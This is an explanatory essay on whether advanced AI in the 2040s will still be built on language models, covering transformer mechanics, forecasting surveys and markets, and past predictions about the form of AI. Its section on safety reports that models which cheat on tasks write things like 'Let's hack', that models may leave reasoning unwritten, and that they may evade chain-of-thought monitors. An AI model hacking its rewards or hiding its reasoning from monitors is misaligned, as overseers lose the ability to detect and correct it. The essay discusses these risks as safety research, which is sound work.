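# Will advanced AI in the 2040s still be built on language models?

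## What is being forecast, and what would count as a new paradigm?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train first to predict the next piece of text, and then to follow instructions, reason and act. A neural network performs a very large number of simple calculations, and its output depends on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training changes these numbers little by little to improve the output. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs, as do the agents that now write software or carry out research for hours or days at a time. Developers have improved these models mainly by scaling them, which means using more computation, data and parameters while keeping the design much the same.

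The leading AI systems of the 2040s may descend from today's language models through a long series of improvements, or they may rest on an approach that researchers have barely tried. Whether they are still language models could differ from one part of a system to another, though people often argue as if the question had a single yes-or-no answer. A forecaster therefore has to specify which part they mean, which requires knowing roughly how present systems work.

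### How developers build a leading system

Nearly all LLMs share one network design, the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, proposed for machine translation. The fullest public accounts of how developers now train such networks come from those who give the finished weights away. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a model with 688 billion parameters, of which about 33 billion take part in processing any one token. (A token is a word or a fragment of one.)

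In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network processes a huge body of text and, at every position, outputs a probability for each token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pretraining accounted for about 8.2 trillion of the roughly 8.5 trillion tokens used to train A.X K2.

The developers then fine-tuned the model on example answers, some with written reasoning and some without, so that a control token can switch the reasoning on or off. Next, they used reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for outcomes instead of training it to imitate examples. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The developers rewarded A.X K2 for following instructions, pleasing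 human judges, using tools and behaving safely. Other teams arrange this stage differently. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes training a separate expert for each domain and then merging the weights, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists into one model.

This later training used to be a small final step. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that it has started to match and overtake pretraining in the computation it uses. A system that gets most of its training from rewards is a language model in a looser sense than OpenAI's GPT-3 was in 2020.

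Models also use computation to produce each answer, which is called test-time compute. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, always writes out reasoning before it replies, and its model card lists three levels of effort that users can choose from. Ordinary software around the model lets it search the web, run code or start more copies of itself. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model of that name can run engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand.

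The model's weights stay fixed throughout this. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives June 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff. Later information reaches the model only as text in its context. An agent can keep notes and reread them, but this doesn't change its weights.

Today's leading closed models are very probably transformers too, perhaps with modified attention, but their makers have not confirmed this for every model. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* lists the models' architecture, size and training methods as undisclosed, though Anthropic does call the 5.1 version a large language model. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper with authors from most of the leading laboratories, states that the transformer underlies nearly all frontier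 systems. In *Beyond Standard LLMs*, the machine-learning writer Raschka classed GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 as transformer-based.

### One step of attention

Attention lets a network weigh other parts of its input as it processes the current part. When a network processes the text "The cup fell off the table, and it broke," it holds a list of numbers, called a vector, for each position. From each vector it computes three new ones, called the query, key and value, using learned weights. Loosely, the query at "it" encodes what kind of information would be useful there, the key at "cup" encodes what kind of information that position offers, and the value at "cup" is the information itself.

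The network compares the query at "it" with the key at each position by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. A good match gives a high score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the average of the values under those weights. If all goes well, the vector at "it" now carries something about the cup. For all positions at once, Vaswani and colleagues write this as

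$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where *Q*, *K* and *V* are the stacked queries, keys and values, and *d<sub>k</sub>* is the number of entries in each key. The division keeps scores from growing so large that softmax puts nearly all the weight on one position and training stalls. To see the arithmetic, suppose three positions score 2, 0 and 0 after the division. Softmax raises *e* to each score, which gives 7.39, 1 and 1, and divides by the total. The first position gets about 79% of the weight and the other two share the remaining 21%.

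A language model blocks each position from using later ones, since otherwise it could copy the token it has to predict. The original transformer, a translation model, ran eight attention operations in parallel in each layer and had six layers in each of its two halves. Kimi K3 has 93 layers. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

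Much of the transformer's success comes from its ability to process every position of a text at once during training. The recurrent networks that came before it had to go through a text step by step, which wastes the parallel power of graphics chips. But the transformer also compares every position with every other, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. Most proposals for changing the architecture aim to reduce that computation.

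### Four levels of form

The description so far mixes four different things, and a forecast about "the form of AI" could be about any of them.

1. The learning principle is the way a system comes by its abilities. In today's systems a neural network starts out knowing nothing, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts its weights to reduce errors or raise rewards. Hand-written rules would be a different principle.
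2. The network architecture is the arrangement of the computation, such as the transformer with its layers of attention.
3. The training objective and data are what the network practises and on what material: predicting the next token of human text, and later earning rewards on tasks.
4. The system built around the model includes its tools, its notes, its subagents and the software that runs them.

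A developer can change any one of these levels without changing the others. Between 2020 and 2026, the first level hardly changed, while reward training transformed the third and tools transformed the fourth.

### Evolution or paradigm shift?

Genewein and colleagues distinguish *evolutions* of the current paradigm from *paradigm shifts*. Their current paradigm is roughly the recipe above: a large transformer, pretraining on human data, several stages of fine-tuning, frozen weights, and then test-time compute, retrieval and tools. An evolution is a change that a very large research community is already pursuing with frontier-scale models. They apply this label broadly, to continual learning, in which a model learns from experience after deployment and retains both the new learning and its earlier skills, and even to Mamba and S4, architectures that replace attention with a fixed-size memory.

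A paradigm shift is more dramatic and involves "completely novel architectures or optimization procedures". They think it would probably come when the evolved version of the current approach hits a ceiling, and they suggest spiking neurons, analog computing, pretraining by RL, or explicit representations of world models. A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. They also count a robust *internal* world model as an evolution of the current approach.

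I think the problem is the criterion, which depends partly on how many researchers and how much money an approach has. Mamba was a novel architecture by ordinary standards, but it counts as an evolution, apparently because so many people work on similar architectures. By that test, a radical idea that was succeeding would tend to be reclassified as an evolution shortly before it became dominant, because it would have attracted researchers and funding.

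Others define the current paradigm differently. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines it as scaling up computation and data, using them for learning and search, and developing algorithms that make both more efficient. This definition covers the game-playing programs that combined deep RL with search, which were not language models, and would also cover most proposals for the 2040s. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is an author of both this paper and *From AGI to ASI*. Korbak and colleagues use the word "paradigm" far more narrowly. They contrast a "reasoning model paradigm" with the "previous paradigm" of pretraining followed by RL from human feedback, so by their usage a shift had already happened by 2025.

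A workable rule lies in between. A change is an evolution if it keeps the learning principle and most of the training method. It is a paradigm shift if it replaces the learning principle, or both the architecture and the training objective, so that the leading systems are no longer built the old way.

Small changes can add up to a large one. When the Solar Open developers moved to a new architecture, they could initialise only about 2.3% of the new model's parameters from the old model's values, yet anyone who knew the first recipe would recognise the second. Twenty years of such steps might produce a system that nobody would call a transformer or a language model, even if the paradigm never shifted in any single year. It therefore makes more sense to compare today's systems with those of the 2040s, level by level, than to look for a sudden change.

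### Five systems, level by level

Five designs illustrate the rule. A hybrid model replaces some attention layers with layers that have a fixed-size memory. A text-diffusion model starts from a block of masked or scrambled tokens and refines many of them at once, whereas an ordinary LLM writes from left to right. A model that reasons without words feeds its internal vectors back into itself instead of writing out its steps. A video-trained world model learns to predict what happens next in a scene. A brain emulation would be a computer simulation of a particular brain, built from a scan.

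| System | Learning principle | Architecture | Objective and data | System around it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid model | Same | Partly new | Same | Same | Evolution |
| Text-diffusion model | Same | Same | New objective, same data | Same | Evolution |
| Wordless reasoner | Same | Partly new | Mostly the same | Same, but with less to read | Evolution |
| Video-trained world model | Same | Transformer or new | New | Probably a planner | Depends on the architecture |
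| Brain emulation | New | New | New | New | Paradigm shift |

The first two rows already exist as products. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers use a substitute for full attention that takes less compute, and the other 24 use full attention. In its announcement, Kimi (2026) reports a gain in scaling efficiency of about 2.5 times over the model's predecessor, partly from better data and training. NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* (2026), a specification page for a text-diffusion model, lists the architecture type as "Transformer".

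One forecaster might predict that the leading system of 2045 will be a transformer, and another that it will be a language model in the strict sense, meaning a next-token predictor. If a text-diffusion system leads, only the first is right. If the leader is a next-token predictor with hardly any full attention left, the second is right, and the first can only argue, unconvincingly, that the system still counts as a transformer. People could already have this dispute about Kimi K3, since three-quarters of its layers no longer use full attention.

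A third forecaster might predict only that the leading system will be a neural network that learns by gradient descent from enormous amounts of data. This forecast would be correct in both worlds, and also if the leading system were a world model trained on video. Only something like the brain emulation would prove it wrong. But it is also the least specific of the three forecasts, and anyone who took it to mean "more ChatGPT" would have misunderstood it.

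### Three forecasts that people run together

Even with the levels sorted out, people who debate the future of LLMs are often answering different questions. Some ask whether scaled LLMs can reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all, some ask what the first AGI will be, and others ask what will lead in the 2040s, which may come long after AGI. Definitions of AGI also differ. The term usually means AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, but Genewein and colleagues define it as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks, a much lower bar.

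Whether LLMs can reach AGI is a question about sufficiency. Genewein and colleagues see a "relatively broad consensus" that the current recipe is not enough for human-level AGI. They also say that some of the *evolutions* will be necessary to get there, so the consensus does not mean that LLMs are a dead end. Someone can believe that scaling alone will fail and still expect the first AGI to be a language model with better memory and the ability to keep learning.

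The first AGI will be built with whichever approach gets there soonest, so the money, chips and people devoted to each approach all matter. A design that could reach AGI in principle may lose to one that gets there five years earlier.

Whether language models will lead AI in the 2040s is a separate question from whether the first AGI will be one. If descendants of LLMs become the first AGI around 2030, by 2040 they will have had ten years or more to help design whatever replaces them as the leading AI of 2045. LLMs might also stall short of AGI and still lead in 2045 because nothing better has been found.

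Much of the available evidence concerns the nearer questions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that the current paradigm will continue, based on evidence about the period to 2030. Google DeepMind expects the paradigm to last longer than that, but says that planning over much longer horizons is hard. Genewein and colleagues extrapolate somewhat further. They estimate that effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, and they calculate that another decade of this growth would increase it by a factor of ten billion. They call predicting true paradigm shifts "near impossible". A forecast for 2045 covers nineteen years, more than twice the nine years that the transformer has existed.

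### Why the form matters for safety

Safety researchers design their methods for particular kinds of system. Google DeepMind's safety plan lists "current paradigm continuation" as the first of its five core assumptions. If progress within the paradigm nearly stops, much of the research loses its relevance, but there is also less danger, because AI never becomes capable enough to cause the severe harms the plan is meant to prevent. If a new paradigm replaces the current one, many of the plans "will no longer be appropriate" and Google DeepMind would have to rethink its approach from the start.

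A central part of the plan is amplified oversight, which means finding a way to judge an AI's actions even after its abilities exceed those of its human overseers, and then training the AI on those judgments. A hybrid model or a world model could still learn from such judgments, but a brain emulation might not. So this part of the plan would probably survive a change in architecture or data, but it might not work if the learning principle changed.

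Monitoring of written reasoning is vulnerable to a different change, because it depends on how transformers pass information. Korbak and colleagues point out that while a transformer works on one token, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. To carry a result from a late layer back to an early one, the model has to write it down as text and read it again. A long enough chain of reasoning must therefore pass through the written chain of thought, which serves as working memory. People can read this text by default, and an automated monitor can flag signs of bad intent in it. Models that cheat on tasks have written things like "Let's hack" before doing so. The method already has gaps, since a model can do some harmful things without much reasoning and may leave part of its reasoning unwritten.

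A model that reasons in internal vectors avoids the bottleneck. That change counts as only an evolution in the table above, but it could damage this safety method more than a far more radical change that kept reasoning in words. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) identifies the same threat, along with changes to RL rewards, and proposes tracking whether a reader can follow the written reasoning and whether it covers what the model needed to reach its answer.

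Monitoring a model's written reasoning may become less useful even if the architecture doesn't change. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), recent frontier models have become better at solving problems with no written reasoning, and this already casts doubt on the future of such monitoring. Its experiments also found that explicit training can make a model's reasoning more informative to a monitor. It is still unknown whether the gains survive further training or a model's attempts at evasion.

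Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers weigh the loss of readable reasoning before adopting a new architecture, and that they document the decision if they deploy the model. If the leading laboratories followed this advice, safety concerns would help shape the systems of the 2040s, favouring designs that keep reasoning in words.

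## What do experts, forecasters and the public expect?

Surveys and prediction markets rarely ask what kind of system will lead AI in the 2040s. They mostly ask whether scaling can produce AGI, when AGI will arrive, or what the first AGI will be built from. The answers still help, but only if readers keep track of which question each number comes from.

### Three-quarters of researchers doubted scaling alone

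The most quoted number comes from a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, ran in its community for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, about 67% were mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Roughly a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

When asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The question was about whether scaling is enough and didn't single out any of the four levels of form, so the 76% could include people who expect the first AGI to be an improved language model as well as people who expect a brain emulation. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, is about language models, although the article correctly describes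 the finding as being about existing AI systems in general. Gizmodo's headline, *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, overstates the result even more.

The answer is also hard to check against later events, because "current approaches" have changed. Developers have greatly expanded reward training since the AAAI panel did its work, between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025. One respondent might regard this as more scaling of the approach they had in mind, and another as something new that scaling lacked. If AGI came from a system trained this way, they could disagree about whether the 76% had been wrong.

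The 76% is the share of people who chose one of the two "unlikely" options, not a probability. If they meant a 15% chance on average and everyone else meant 60%, the group's average probability that scaling would suffice would be about 26%, which is low but much too high to rule scaling out.

It is also unclear how many people the 76% represents, because respondents chose which themes to answer. Slightly over 55% of the 475 respondents answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI. If the share answering the AGI questions fell in the same range, there were between about 110 and 200 doubters. Gizmodo reports the figure as 76% of all 475 respondents, which would be 361 people.

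Two members of the AAAI panel gave Gizmodo nearly opposite warnings about such opinions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought public discussion accepted the hype about AI too readily. Henry Kautz, who chaired the chapter on factuality, thought most people, including AI researchers, underestimate the best systems because perceptions lag the technology by a year or two. If Kautz is right, a survey from early 2025 partly reflects researchers' opinions of 2023 models.

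### What the doubters wanted to add

AAAI also asked about symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules and processes them with logic or search, as a proof checker does. Respondents estimated the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques a system would need for human-level reasoning, and 61.8% put it at half or more. About a quarter put it at 75% or more, and 38.2% put it at 25% or less.

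Whether this means neural networks will lose their central place depends on what the percentage measures, which could be lines of code, computation or the share of the reasoning. If the learning principle itself has to become half symbolic, the respondents were predicting a paradigm shift. If it is enough for a language model to call a proof checker and run the programs it writes, the symbolic half can be in the system around the model. Today's agents already have some symbolic components there.

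Other answers fit the milder reading better. Only 23.7% of those who took the reasoning questions thought a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning, while 76.9% rated integrating learning and reasoning as very important, so they seem to have wanted a combination. They were also an interested group, since 79% said reasoning was relevant to their own research. The panel lists as an open research question whether AGI-level reasoning needs breakthroughs beyond both LLMs and traditional symbolic methods.

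The trade publication RTInsights reported a starker figure from the same survey. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025), 84% of respondents thought that neural networks alone would not be enough for AGI. The important word is "alone". A neural network with a logic engine attached would satisfy these respondents, and many people would still call it a deep-learning system. (Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers, so it includes LLMs.)

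Embodiment, the idea that intelligence develops through a body acting in a real environment, also had support. Of the 31% of respondents who chose that theme, 75% agreed that it was important for the future of AI research, and 72% considered robotics useful or essential to work on embodied AI. AAAI warns that these respondents selected themselves. Its chapter on embodiment argues that a system which only watches video or reads text cannot learn how to act, because it never tests its beliefs by intervening. But the chapter does not call a body strictly necessary for learning about causes, and it describes the use of LLMs to generate robot plans as good work. A robot of the 2040s might therefore contain a language model trained partly on the results of the robot's own movements, which would change the training data but keep the learning principle and perhaps the architecture.

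### Near-certainty about deep learning, even odds on transformers

Questions on forecasting sites are more precise than those in the AAAI survey and have written rules for settling them. On Metaculus, users submit probabilities and the site combines them. On Manifold, users trade shares with play money, and the price of a share serves as the probability.

Barnett asked Metaculus users about the learning principle in *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* is about the architecture. Two more architecture questions, Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* and one on Metaculus by Aldred and elifland, have a much earlier deadline. Both are about whether transformers will still hold the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027.

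| Question | Level | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AGI based on deep learning (Barnett) | Learning principle | Late 2024 | 267 | 95% (median) |
| First AGI a transformer (Manifold) | Architecture | February 2026 | Not shown | 44% |
| Transformers ahead in January 2027 (Aldred and elifland) | Architecture | Autumn 2024 | 13 | 72% |
| Transformers ahead in January 2027 (Manifold) | Architecture | April 2026 | 129 | 64% |

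The first two rows both concern the first AGI. Taken at face value, they mean that it will almost certainly use deep learning but is slightly more likely than not to have an architecture other than the transformer. Subtracting one forecast from the other leaves about a 50% chance of a deep-learning system that isn't a transformer. This estimate is rough, because the forecasts come from different people, were made more than a year apart, and may use different tests for AGI. It is still broadly consistent with the AAAI results, since a person can doubt that scaling is enough, want symbolic tools and expect a successor to the transformer while remaining confident in deep learning.

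Most of that 50% could be new architectures trained in the old way, which would be an evolution rather than a paradigm shift. Neither question covers the training objective.

Forecasters on Barnett's question were less uniformly confident in deep learning than the median suggests. Their mean forecast was 84.8%, even though at least half of the forecasts were 95% or higher. If the site weighted forecasters the same way for the mean and the median, the lower half averaged only about 70 to 75%. A substantial minority apparently thought something other than deep learning had a real chance.

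Manifold's price for a transformer AGI deserves less trust than the Metaculus median. It fell from 51% to 44% in about three weeks, and the pages record no event that would explain the drop. One trader had spent 100 units of play money on "yes" and was publicly looking for someone to take the other side, which is a sign of a thin market. Traders may also have to wait until 2049 for a payout. If there is no AGI by then, the market cancels all bets, so the price is a probability *given* that AGI arrives in time. The price supports only a rough estimate of about half, with a wide margin.

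Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* is even weaker evidence. (A multimodal model handles images or sound as well as text.) Only ten people had traded when the price implied a 63% chance that this model would be transformer-like, and the question's creator alone will decide which model is the most capable.

### The Rush and Frankle wager

The Manifold question about January 2027 mirrors a bet between two machine-learning researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush. They bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the best results in "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing" on 1 January 2027. The bet concerns only the architecture, so a transformer trained by a completely different method would still count in the transformer's favour.

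On Manifold, the probability that the transformer would stay ahead rose from 56% in August 2025, with 126 traders, to 64% the following April, with 129. Taken literally, the later figure implies a 36% chance that something else would overtake the transformer within nine months. That is hard to believe, because nearly all the leading models were transformers and a large model takes many months to develop. Thin trading and doubts about how the judges will treat borderline cases are better explanations. One trader stopped betting against the transformer after coming to expect that researchers would "mostly abandon architecture search" and work on reinforcement learning instead. This trader still expected AI to change a great deal, but in how it is trained.

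Traders also asked what "Transformer-like" covers. One asked about mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised subnetworks. According to another trader, Rush said such a model counts as long as the experts are transformers. Somebody else asked about hybrids such as Jamba. The only reply came from a fellow trader, who thought combinations should count if the added components weren't themselves breakthroughs. This doesn't help much with a hybrid in which the added component does most of the computation.

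Manifold's question about the first AGI has a stricter rule. A hybrid counts as a transformer only if attention does more than half of the mixing of information between tokens, measured by parameter count in the relevant layers. "Linear attention" counts as attention, but recurrence, in which a network updates a memory as it moves through the text, does not.

The trouble is that linear attention can be both. In its simplest form, it leaves out the softmax step. The output at position *t* is then a sum of the values at all positions so far, each multiplied by how well its key matches the current query:

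$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t} v_i\,(k_i^{\top}q_t)=\Big(\sum_{i\le t} v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)q_t=S_t\,q_t,\qquad S_t=S_{t-1}+v_t k_t^{\top}$$

The first expression looks like attention because it compares the query with every earlier key. But the query is the same in every term, so it can be moved outside the sum, leaving a table of numbers, *S*, that the network updates once per token. The table never grows, so the network can also be described as a recurrent network with a fixed-size memory. The two descriptions give identical outputs, so a judge choosing between them would only be choosing what to call the network.

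Whether Kimi K3 counts as a transformer could depend on how a judge classifies its more efficient substitute for full attention. If the judge calls it linear attention, every layer counts as attention and the model is a transformer. If the judge calls it recurrence, only 24 of the 93 layers, or about 26%, count as attention, and the model fails the test, assuming that the layers have similar numbers of parameters.

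For closed models, the judges may not even have a layer count, because developers such as Anthropic don't publish their architectures. In that case, Manifold's rule relies on how the developer markets the model, so a company could decide the outcome by calling its product a transformer or a "post-transformer" system. Anyone forecasting the architecture of 2045 faces a bigger version of this problem, since designers will have had nearly two more decades to build models that don't fit existing categories.

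### Would AGI come before the 2040s, or during them?

The design of the first AGI has different implications for the 2040s depending on when that AGI arrives. The most careful recent survey of when people expect AGI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It repeatedly surveys the same AI scientists, economists, industry professionals, policy researchers, members of the US public and superforecasters, who have strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that surveys of experts suffer from framing effects, selection bias and anchoring, the pull of whatever number a person sees first. Asking the same people repeatedly at least lets researchers see whether individuals change their minds.

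The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. This definition is far more demanding than Genewein and colleagues' median-human test.

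The median expert gave an 80% chance that such a system would exist before 2100. If it did, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so the probability attached to each date has to be multiplied by the 80% chance that it does. The result is about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050. This calculation is approximate because it combines medians from two questions. It suggests that about a fifth of the probability falls in the 2040s or close to their edges, and that the most likely single outcome is still no AGI by this test in 2050. The leading AI of the 2040s may therefore be a very capable system that falls short of AGI, and a market on the first AGI would provide little information about it.

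The panelists forecast when more than half of LEAP's members would *agree* that AGI exists. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticises the institute for presenting the results of an earlier question of this kind as probabilities of the events themselves. The date of agreement can differ from the date AGI arrives, because a cautious panel might take several years to recognise an AGI, or its members might disagree about whether a system covers every occupation.

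There are better reasons to suspect that the predicted dates are too late. In the same survey wave, experts forecast the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. The median expert predicted a time horizon of 3.4 hours at 80% success for the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR's result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model was 3.1 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* had already acknowledged that the institute's panelists underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.

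The earlier AGI arrives, the more likely the first one is to be a language model, because untested designs would have less time to catch up. But an earlier arrival may make language models less likely to still lead in the 2040s, because AI would have more time to help design its successors.

The wave also included a question about what would enable or block AGI by 2040, which bears much more directly on whether advanced AI will still be built on language models. The institute's summary of highlights doesn't include the answers. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), panelists explaining their forecasts had disagreed about whether improved LLMs would be enough for science or new architectures were needed.

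Members of the public expect slower progress than experts or superforecasters do. Their median date for a model that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. They also expected AI to have less impact by 2040, rating it 7.25 on average, compared with the experts' 8.06, on a ten-point scale where 7 is the technology of a decade and 8 the technology of a century. The public's average had barely changed from 7.18 in the summer of 2025, while the superforecasters' had risen from 7.50 to 7.89.

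These answers are about how fast AI will progress and how important it will be, so they don't show whether the public expects it to still be built on language models. Someone who expects slow progress might think language models will improve gradually for decades, or that they will stall until a different approach comes along.

### What leaders in the industry expect

People who run AI laboratories know more than most survey respondents about unreleased systems and research plans, but they also have a financial stake in the answer. A company raising billions for data centres benefits if investors believe that scaling will work, while a start-up with a different design benefits if investors believe it won't.

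Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has taken a middle position. According to the background notes to a Manifold question on whether transformers are enough for AGI, he gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, though not from models built exactly like today's. This forecast covers both the date and the form of the first AGI, but it doesn't specify how much the design would change, so a language model with continual learning would also fit it. Genewein and colleagues, who work at his company, hold a similar position. The position also suits Google commercially, because the company sells language models and funds research into what might replace them, so it stands to gain from either outcome.

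ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for digital technologies, collects similar statements. One, made to *TIME*, put AGI five to ten years away, given a few big breakthroughs beyond today's LLMs. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin suggested a date before 2030. The report contrasts these with a 2023 survey of nearly 3,000 machine-learning researchers, who gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, and with the views of sceptics who don't think that scaling current LLMs leads to AGI. The statement to *TIME* shows that someone can expect AGI soon without believing that scaling alone will achieve it, if they also expect the breakthroughs soon.

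Others are more confident in the present approach. In a question session with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one respondent said the argument that LLMs are "fundamentally limited" had "taken repeated hits" over the previous two years, most obviously from reasoning models. The respondent was addressing whether LLMs are sufficient for advanced AI, and the evidence given was that models had kept doing things critics thought they couldn't.

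Such evidence doesn't settle which architecture will lead, because a design can be replaced without reaching a limit on what it can do. In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach expects something to follow the transformer, largely because of the computation and memory it needs. Attention takes a lot of computation for long texts, and a large model's stored keys and values for a million tokens can take up hundreds of gigabytes of memory. On this view, a successor would only have to match the transformer's abilities with much less computation and memory. Dubach could be right that most language models will have stopped using transformers by the 2040s even if the AI Futures Project is right that language models will reach AGI.

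## How have past forecasts about the form of AI fared?

AI forecasts often get the date wrong but can still describe the right kind of machine. In his 1950 essay *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing expected that by about 2000 a computer could often pass for a person in a five-minute conversation, which was roughly two decades too early. He also suggested that programmers build a "child machine" and educate it, partly through rewards and punishments, instead of writing an adult mind by hand. As a forecast that AI would rely on learning, this was very good.

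### Learning machines and hand-written knowledge

In July 1958 the US Navy and the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, an early neural network. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In the demonstration, a computer simulating a perceptron learned over about fifty trials to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The forecast failed for the perceptron itself, which never walked or talked. It looks much better as a forecast about the learning method, because Rosenblatt's machine learned by adjusting numerical weights after its mistakes, and language models also learn by adjusting weights to reduce their errors.

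Eleven years later, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved that a network with one layer of adjustable weights cannot compute certain simple functions. The smallest example is "one or the other, but not both". Take a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, which fires when *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> is greater than a threshold θ. It has to stay silent when both inputs are 0, fire when exactly one is 1, and stay silent when both are 1. That requires

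$$\theta\ge 0,\qquad w_1>\theta,\qquad w_2>\theta,\qquad w_1+w_2\le\theta$$

The middle two conditions add up to *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> > 2θ, and since θ isn't negative, this sum is also greater than θ. This contradicts the last condition, so no weights work. A second layer solves the problem. One hidden unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first.

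Minsky and Papert proved a limit of the simplest neural networks, and expected it to apply to neural networks in general. They knew that more layers would add power, but their "intuitive judgement" was that the extension would prove "sterile". Their proof still holds, but they were badly wrong about both the architecture and the learning principle.

Many researchers of the 1970s and 1980s instead expected intelligence to come from explicit symbols and rules. In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that a system for manipulating symbols has everything that general intelligence needs, and that any intelligent system must be one. Expert systems were the commercial version of this approach. To build one, programmers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as if-then rules. Digital Equipment Corporation saved a lot of money by using an expert system called XCON to configure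 computer orders. But XCON grew to thousands of rules, which staff had to keep rewriting as the products changed. The wider market for expert systems collapsed in the late 1980s.

Japan made the largest bet on AI based on logical inference. In 1982 its trade ministry started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme that cost roughly $400 million, to build parallel inference computers that could converse, translate and reason from large stores of knowledge. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned Americans in a 1983 book that Japan might take over the computer industry this way. The engineers did build fast parallel inference machines, but hardly anyone wanted them, and the project ended without the promised abilities. Its planners were right that AI would need massively parallel hardware, but wrong that the hardware would be used for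 logical inference.

Douglas Lenat's Cyc was the most persistent attempt. In 1984 his team began writing common-sense knowledge into a database by hand, and in 1986 he estimated that it would need at least 250,000 rules. He and Feigenbaum expected that by around the mid-1990s Cyc would know enough to acquire most further knowledge by reading ordinary text. After some 2,000 person-years of work, it held about 30 million facts and rules, and people were still adding them by hand. Lenat was right that AI could get most of its knowledge by reading, but LLMs do this without the hand-built foundation he thought was necessary.

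### The brain as a blueprint

Other forecasters expected AI to come from copying the human brain, the one working example of general intelligence. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that reverse-engineering the brain would yield effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. The neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED audience in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. The economist Robin Hanson based his book *The Age of Em* on the assumption that emulated brains would arrive before other human-level AI.

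Markram's European project ended in 2023 without having simulated a human brain. In 2024 researchers published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram is still far from a working emulation. Kurzweil's prediction of when capable AI would arrive now looks better than his prediction of how it would be built, while the opposite is true of Turing's.

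In a 2010 talk, the year he co-founded DeepMind, Demis Hassabis recommended the milder idea of looking for the brain's algorithms without copying its wiring. This forecast was partly right about the learning principle, since the basic units of neural networks come from a simplified picture of neurons. But the transformer came out of work on machine translation, not from any discovery about the brain.

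### Three surveys that asked which approach would work

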